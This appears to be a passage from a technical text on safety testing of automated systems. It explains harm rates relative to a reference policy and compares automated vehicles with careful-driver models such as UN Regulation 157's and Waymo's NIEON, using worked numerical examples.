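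The main difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumed correlation ρ between the two outcomes. With normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is

HR = Φ((r′ − r)/σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

Here r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, r′ and s′ are those under the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the chosen action is better by 0.5 on average and both standard deviations are 1. The harm rate is 36% if ρ = 0, 31% if ρ = 0.5 and 13% if ρ = 0.9. The data are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which value of ρ is right. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

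In a simulator, a paired comparison shows both outcomes, so the tester doesn't have to assume a correlation between them. Li and colleagues define harm by the outcome at a single step, but a mistake may take longer to cause a failure, so the tester should compare whole episodes.

Harm relative to a reference also excludes failures that both policies share. The new landing policy failed from ten starts where the old one also failed, and none of these failures counts as harm. If the reference always crashed, no policy could cause harm by this definition. A limit on harm is therefore useful as an addition to a limit on the total failure probability.

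### Models of a careful driver

A tester can also replace the recorded human with an explicit model of how a good driver would respond. Fatigue and distraction don't affect the model, and anyone can inspect its assumptions and apply it to situations no human driver has faced.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which collisions an automated system should be able to prevent. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

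Suppose a car cuts in and keeps travelling 10 m/s slower than the car behind. The careful model driver closes 11.5 m of the gap before starting to brake, 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and 3.9 m at full braking, so the driver can avoid a collision if the initial gap is at least about 21 m. An automated car that hits the other vehicle when the initial gap is 25 m has done worse than the model driver, but at 15 m the model driver would have crashed too.

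Waymo compares its software with a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict (NIEON). This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes that Waymo published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The set of crashes was small, and Waymo developed both the software and the model.

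A driver model's reaction times and braking need to match measurements of attentive people in similar situations. The model also needs a separate rule for how conflicts begin, because a model of emergency braking can show whether a car responded well to a danger, but not whether a careful driver would have avoided it by slowing down earlier.

Even if the model of a human driver is accurate, a tester who treats it as the goal can excuse too many crashes. In the example above, an automated car that reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked in the same way would need a gap of only about 12.5 m. If it crashed from 15 m, the tester would excuse the crash because a human would have crashed too, even though the automated car could have avoided it.
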